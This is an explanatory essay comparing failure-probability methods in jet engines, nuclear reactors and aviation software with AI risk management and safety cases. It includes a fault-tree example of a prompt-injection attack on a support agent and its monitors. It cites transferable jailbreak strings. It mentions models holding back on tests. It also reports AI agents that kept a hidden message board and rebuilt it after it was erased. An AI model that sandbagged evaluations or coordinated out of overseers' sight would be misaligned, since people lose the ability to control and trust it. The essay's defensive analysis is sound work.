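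Tests check the parts of the analysis that engineers can't calculate reliably. In the best-known test, the manufacturer breaks off a blade in a running engine, and the casing must stop it from flying out sideways. High-speed cameras and strain gauges record the test, and engineers compare the results with their computer model, according to EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Engines (CS-E) Amendment 7* (2023). A manufacturer can also use evidence from blade failures in similar engines. Predictions of debris leaving through the front or back are less reliable, and EASA accepts judgement there too.

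The disks that hold an engine's blades have too much energy for the casing to contain them if they burst. The rules don't require a failure rate for these bursts, because nobody can sensibly estimate one. EASA explains that they require three plans instead. The first establishes how loads, temperatures and material flaws affect the disk, so that airlines can withdraw it before it becomes dangerous. The other two control its manufacture and maintenance. EASA's *AMC 25.901(c)* (2022) notes that a burst disk is also exempt from the rule that links a failure's permitted probability to its severity for the whole aircraft.

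Engineers can eventually check the estimates against service history. By the 3/n rule, confirming a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 30 million hours without the failure. A fleet of 2,000 engines that each fly 3,000 hours a year needs five years to accumulate those hours, so the regulator has to approve the engine long before the evidence exists. The FAA's *CAAM3 report* compiles this kind of record for 2001 to 2012 and gives rates of hazardous events per 100 million departures.

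Engineers learn from accidents what their analysis missed. In 2018, a fan blade broke on a Southwest Airlines flight. Parts of the engine's inlet and outer cover came off, a fragment broke a cabin window, and a passenger died. The engine type had met the blade requirement many years earlier. Investigators traced the break to metal fatigue, and regulators ordered inspections of the same type of blade on other aircraft. The lesson from one engine applies to others of its type because their blades are the same and can crack in the same way.

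### Reactor estimates and the record

No method existed for calculating the risk of an ordinary American reactor until 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Before then, regulators relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection, and they did not directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?"

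Analysts now use *event trees*, which start with a disturbance and branch each time a safety system either works or fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, all its backup generators fail in one of 1,000 such cases, and power fails to return before the batteries run out in one of ten of those. That sequence damages the core 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 5 × 10⁻⁶, times per year. Analysts get the numbers for the branches from fault trees and component records. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the core gives the *core damage frequency*, and further branches for the containment building give the frequency of a large release of radioactive material.

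Countries use these results differently, as Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, show in an international survey. Some examples:

| Country | Core damage per reactor-year | Large release per reactor-year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ (early releases) | Objectives |
| Japan | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | Objectives |
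| Finland | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Limits for new plants, objectives for existing ones |
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁶ | "Practically eliminated" (early releases, new plants) | Limits |
| Germany | None | None | The regulator sets no numerical criteria |

NRC describes the American safety goals as generic guidance and not a basis for specific licensing decisions. The more fundamental goals concern people. For someone living near a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, which analysts usually translate into 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. An NRC transcript shows that in 2000 the Commission rejected a proposal to give the core-damage figure the same status. The Commission had also proposed studying a guideline of 10⁻⁶ for any large release, but NRC (1998) reports that its staff had difficulty developing one.

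The figure of 10⁻⁴ partly reflects what analysts could hope to demonstrate. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee thought sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures would make it hard to show with great confidence that fuel melts much less often than that. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release if the fuel does melt.

Severe core damage has been more frequent than many estimates predict. Commercial power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three famous accidents caused severe core damage in that time, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged core per 4,000. Including less severe accidents at early plants would raise the rate.

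A true rate of 10⁻⁴ would have produced two accidents on average, so three would not be surprising. At 10⁻⁵, the chance of three or more would be only about 0.1%. The record is therefore consistent with the American objective, but it is strong evidence that reactors have not averaged 10⁻⁵. It is weaker evidence about a particular modern plant, because Chernobyl had a design that Western regulators would not have approved, and operators changed their equipment after each accident.

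Omissions can also make an estimate too low. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that risk studies considered only damage to the core, although the pools that store used fuel are also dangerous. Some regulators now include the pools. Gordon and colleagues report that, 15 years after Fukushima, regulators are still working on the problem of accidents that affect several reactors at one site.

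### Aviation software gets no failure rate

An airliner's software can cause a crash, but its developers don't assign it a failure probability. They follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that regulators accept for airborne software. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, Level D has 26 and Level E has none. The objectives include tracing every requirement to the code that implements it and testing that code in detail. At Level A, someone other than the author must check many of the results.

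DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, warns that its software levels don't correspond to failure rates. Engineers can measure how quickly a valve wears out, but a programming error causes a failure whenever the program receives an input that triggers it. Every copy of the program has the same error. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket lost both of its guidance computers within a fraction of a second of each other because they ran the same code and had to convert a number that was too large for a 16-bit integer.

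A supplement called DO-333 lets developers use formal proofs to meet some of these objectives. The method must be sound, and the developers must justify its assumptions. They must also still test the compiled program on its real hardware. Airbus had already replaced some tests of small program units with proofs for the A380.

This precedent is useful for an agent's scaffolding, where a proof could support a safety argument without yielding a failure rate. It is much less useful for the language model itself, which would fail one of the standard's most basic objectives because nobody can trace any of its weights to a requirement.

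### A fault tree for an AI agent

Suppose a company's AI support agent reads emails and can look up customers' records. The unwanted event is the agent sending someone else's record to an attacker who planted an instruction in an email. The company has three safeguards: a filter for incoming emails, a monitor that reviews the agent's planned actions, and a filter for outgoing messages. Each misses one attack in 100.

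An attack succeeds only if all three safeguards fail, so their failures feed into an AND gate. Engineers often allow for shared causes with the *beta-factor model*, in which a fraction β of each safeguard's failures, here a tenth, comes from a cause that defeats all three safeguards.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All three fail independently | 0.01³ | 10⁻⁶ |
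| A tenth of failures share a cause | 0.001 + 0.009³ | About 10⁻³ |
| As above, with a fourth safeguard of the same kind | 0.001 + 0.009⁴ | About 10⁻³ |
| Two share causes, but the third fails independently | (0.001 + 0.009²) × 0.01 | About 10⁻⁵ |

With 10,000 attacks a year, the first line means one stolen record in a century and the second means about ten a year. Adding a fourth similar safeguard hardly helps, because the shared cause of failure defeats it too. Replacing one safeguard with a different kind reduces the risk about a hundredfold. For example, the company could use ordinary code that sends each customer's record only to the address on file. Proving that no message bypasses this code would reduce the risk further.

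The fault tree also needs an OR gate for attacks that bypass the safeguards. If one attack in 10,000 reaches a forgotten tool that can send messages without any check, the total probability of failure per attack is at least 10⁻⁴, even with three independent safeguards.

The company can test for shared causes with relatively few attacks. It runs 10,000 attacks and applies every safeguard to each one, even if an earlier safeguard has already blocked it. Each safeguard should miss about 100 attacks. If a tenth of the misses share a cause, about ten attacks will get past all three safeguards, whereas if the safeguards are independent, there is only about a 1% chance that any will. This test can refute the claim of 10⁻⁶, but confirming it would take about three million attacks without a success, and the result would hold only for attacks like those in the test.

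### Why safeguards fail together

Shared causes have disabled redundant systems in both industries. In 1983, mechanics serviced all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet and left out the same oil seals on each. All three engines lost oil, and the crew landed safely only because they restarted one. The FAA lists wrongly fitted seals among the errors that have repeatedly affected several engines, and suggests that manufacturers advise against servicing all of an aircraft's engines during the same maintenance visit. In 1989, a disk burst in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The crash killed 112 people. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at once.

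Software written by separate teams can also fail together. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program independently to the same specification, then ran a million tests. Several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because some inputs were difficult for everyone.

AI safeguards often have more in common than those programs did. A company may build the agent, the monitor and the filters from one model with different instructions. Models from different companies learn from much of the same internet text, and some learn from each other's outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023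 that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of openly available models often worked on commercial models too, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. That exception suggests that differences in training can reduce shared failures. Neither study gives a value of β for a particular set of safeguards, so a developer has to measure it.

### What engines have that AI systems lack

**Known failure modes.** Engineers know what parts an engine has and have studied how metal fails for more than a century. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a language model can fail. In an August 2026 post, a verification engineer at Foretellix, which makes tools for testing self-driving cars, proposes a partial substitute. Developers would map possible situations, for example by what someone asks for, who asks and how the model should react. They would record which combinations they have tested and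 count the rest as remaining risk. This is better than an unstructured collection of tests, but the map would still omit any category that nobody had thought of.

Jet engine designs are stable, and a type can stay in service for decades. If the manufacturer changes a few parts, the FAA lets it limit the new analysis to those parts, any new operating conditions, and their effects on the rest of the engine. AI companies release new models every few months, and retraining can change every weight, so they can't treat any part of the model as unchanged. Failure data from an old model may therefore be of little use in estimating how often the new one will fail.

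AI developers have more usage data than engine makers, since a popular model answers more queries in a day than an engine type logs flight hours in a year. But their records of failures are much less complete, because a user who gets dangerous help from a model has no reason to tell anyone, whereas an uncontrolled engine fire is almost always reported.

A jet engine manufacturer declares the range of speeds, altitudes and temperatures in which its engine will work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that risk management likewise starts by defining a system's intended use and boundaries. But most existing standards for AI risk date from before general-purpose models and mainly address narrow systems. A company can define the range of an agent that only books appointments. It can't do this for a model that accepts any text, except by listing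 forbidden uses and hoping that the model or a filter recognises them.

**Jet engines and reactors have no adversary inside them.** A crack grows at the same rate whether or not an inspector is watching. Reactor figures often leave out deliberate attacks, and France's core-damage limit for new plants explicitly excludes malicious acts. The Foretellix engineer argues that testing a mostly well-behaved model resembles safety engineering, while defending against a model with hostile goals resembles security and is far harder.

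The agents that attacked Hugging Face show the difference. According to the same post, they had kept their message board in an internal software repository since early May. OpenAI erased it in July without knowing it existed, and the agents rebuilt it within days by another method. A fault tree would normally treat the erasure as a repair, but because the agents changed methods, a failure rate calculated from the first board would not have helped predict the second.

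Narrow AI systems come closer to meeting most of these conditions. The collision-avoidance networks that verifiers can already handle have a fixed design, a known purpose and a limited range of inputs, so engineers can include them in an ordinary fault tree.

### Safety cases for frontier models

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published templates. A safety case may contain failure rates but doesn't have to, so it suits a field with few reliable numbers.

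Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. AI developers mostly write theirs at the end, reporting that tests found no dangerous behaviour and concluding that they can release the model. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft's safety comes from design decisions that engineers can explain, and that not crashing in tests isn't enough for it to be considered safe.

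One of its examples is a published template that contains the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Test results appear directly beneath the claim, with no argument for why they would establish it. A model might fail the tests because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it held back. A proper argument would have to address each of these explanations.

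This criticism is largely right, but it understates a technical difficulty. An engineer can make a disk thicker and calculate how much longer it will last. AI developers can remove texts about weapons from the training data, which is the kind of design decision the paper recommends, but they can't yet calculate how much safer this makes the model. If they started the safety case earlier, they would record more decisions and expose more assumptions, but they would still lack the theory needed for that calculation.

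Other researchers doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. They accept that a bad one can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made. An AI company under pressure to release a model has an obvious motive to write a document like this.

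Ziosi and colleagues cover each stage of risk management, including setting criteria, estimating likelihood and deciding which risks are acceptable. They sort the open problems into those where scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it well. A regulator can require companies to follow an agreed method, but setting a numerical threshold can't settle a scientific disagreement about likelihood.

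### The numbers in AI law

AI laws set numerical thresholds for training computation and harm rather than for failure rates. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

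These figures determine which models the rules cover and how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Neither law sets a maximum probability for such a catastrophe. A comparable engine rule would cover all engines above a certain thrust and define a serious accident, but would omit the 10⁻⁷ limit on the probability of one.

### Whether to demand a failure figure

The best argument for numerical limits comes from the NRC's advisory committee. In 1979 it acknowledged that judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought numerical goals would provide yardsticks for that judgement. A company that has to calculate a figure must also list the ways its system can fail, and others can then dispute the list. In the support-agent example, the calculation shows, even without precise probabilities, that a fourth filter is nearly useless and that the forgotten tool needs attention.

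Numbers also make a political choice visible. The committee's 1980 proposal put a price of $1 million on preventing each later cancer death and $5 million on preventing each early death. Many people would object to those amounts, but they would know what the committee had proposed. If an AI company says only that its risks are "acceptable", outsiders can't tell whether it means one in a thousand or one in a million.

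The argument against requiring failure figures for AI systems is that companies will supply them even if nobody can calculate them. British regulators judge nuclear sites against targets for accidents that kill 100 people. The chance should be at most 10⁻⁵ per year, and below 10⁻⁷ regulators generally don't press for improvements. If a government applied the same targets to AI companies, no company could confirm such low rates by testing, and a fault tree would need values for how often a model turns hostile and how often the monitors would notice. Two honest analysts could reach figures that differ by a factor of 1,000, and a company could choose the analyst with the lower one. A published figure of 10⁻⁶ might then make people less cautious than no figure would, especially if it left out the chance that the risk analysis itself is wrong.

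Engine regulators avoid part of this problem by asking for numbers only where engineers can support them. An AI regulator could likewise require measured failure rates for filters and monitors, including how often they fail together, and either proofs or ordinary reliability data for the software that contains the agent. The safety analysis would have to state that the model itself has no failure figure, as an engine maker's analysis must for disks.

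The regulator would then need requirements to replace the number. Engineers know how cracks grow in a disk, so they can set a date by which airlines must remove it. Nobody knows how to set a comparable limit for a frontier model, such as an amount of use or a level of ability below which it won't cause serious harm. Until someone does, the regulator can only limit what the model can reach and how much damage it could do there.
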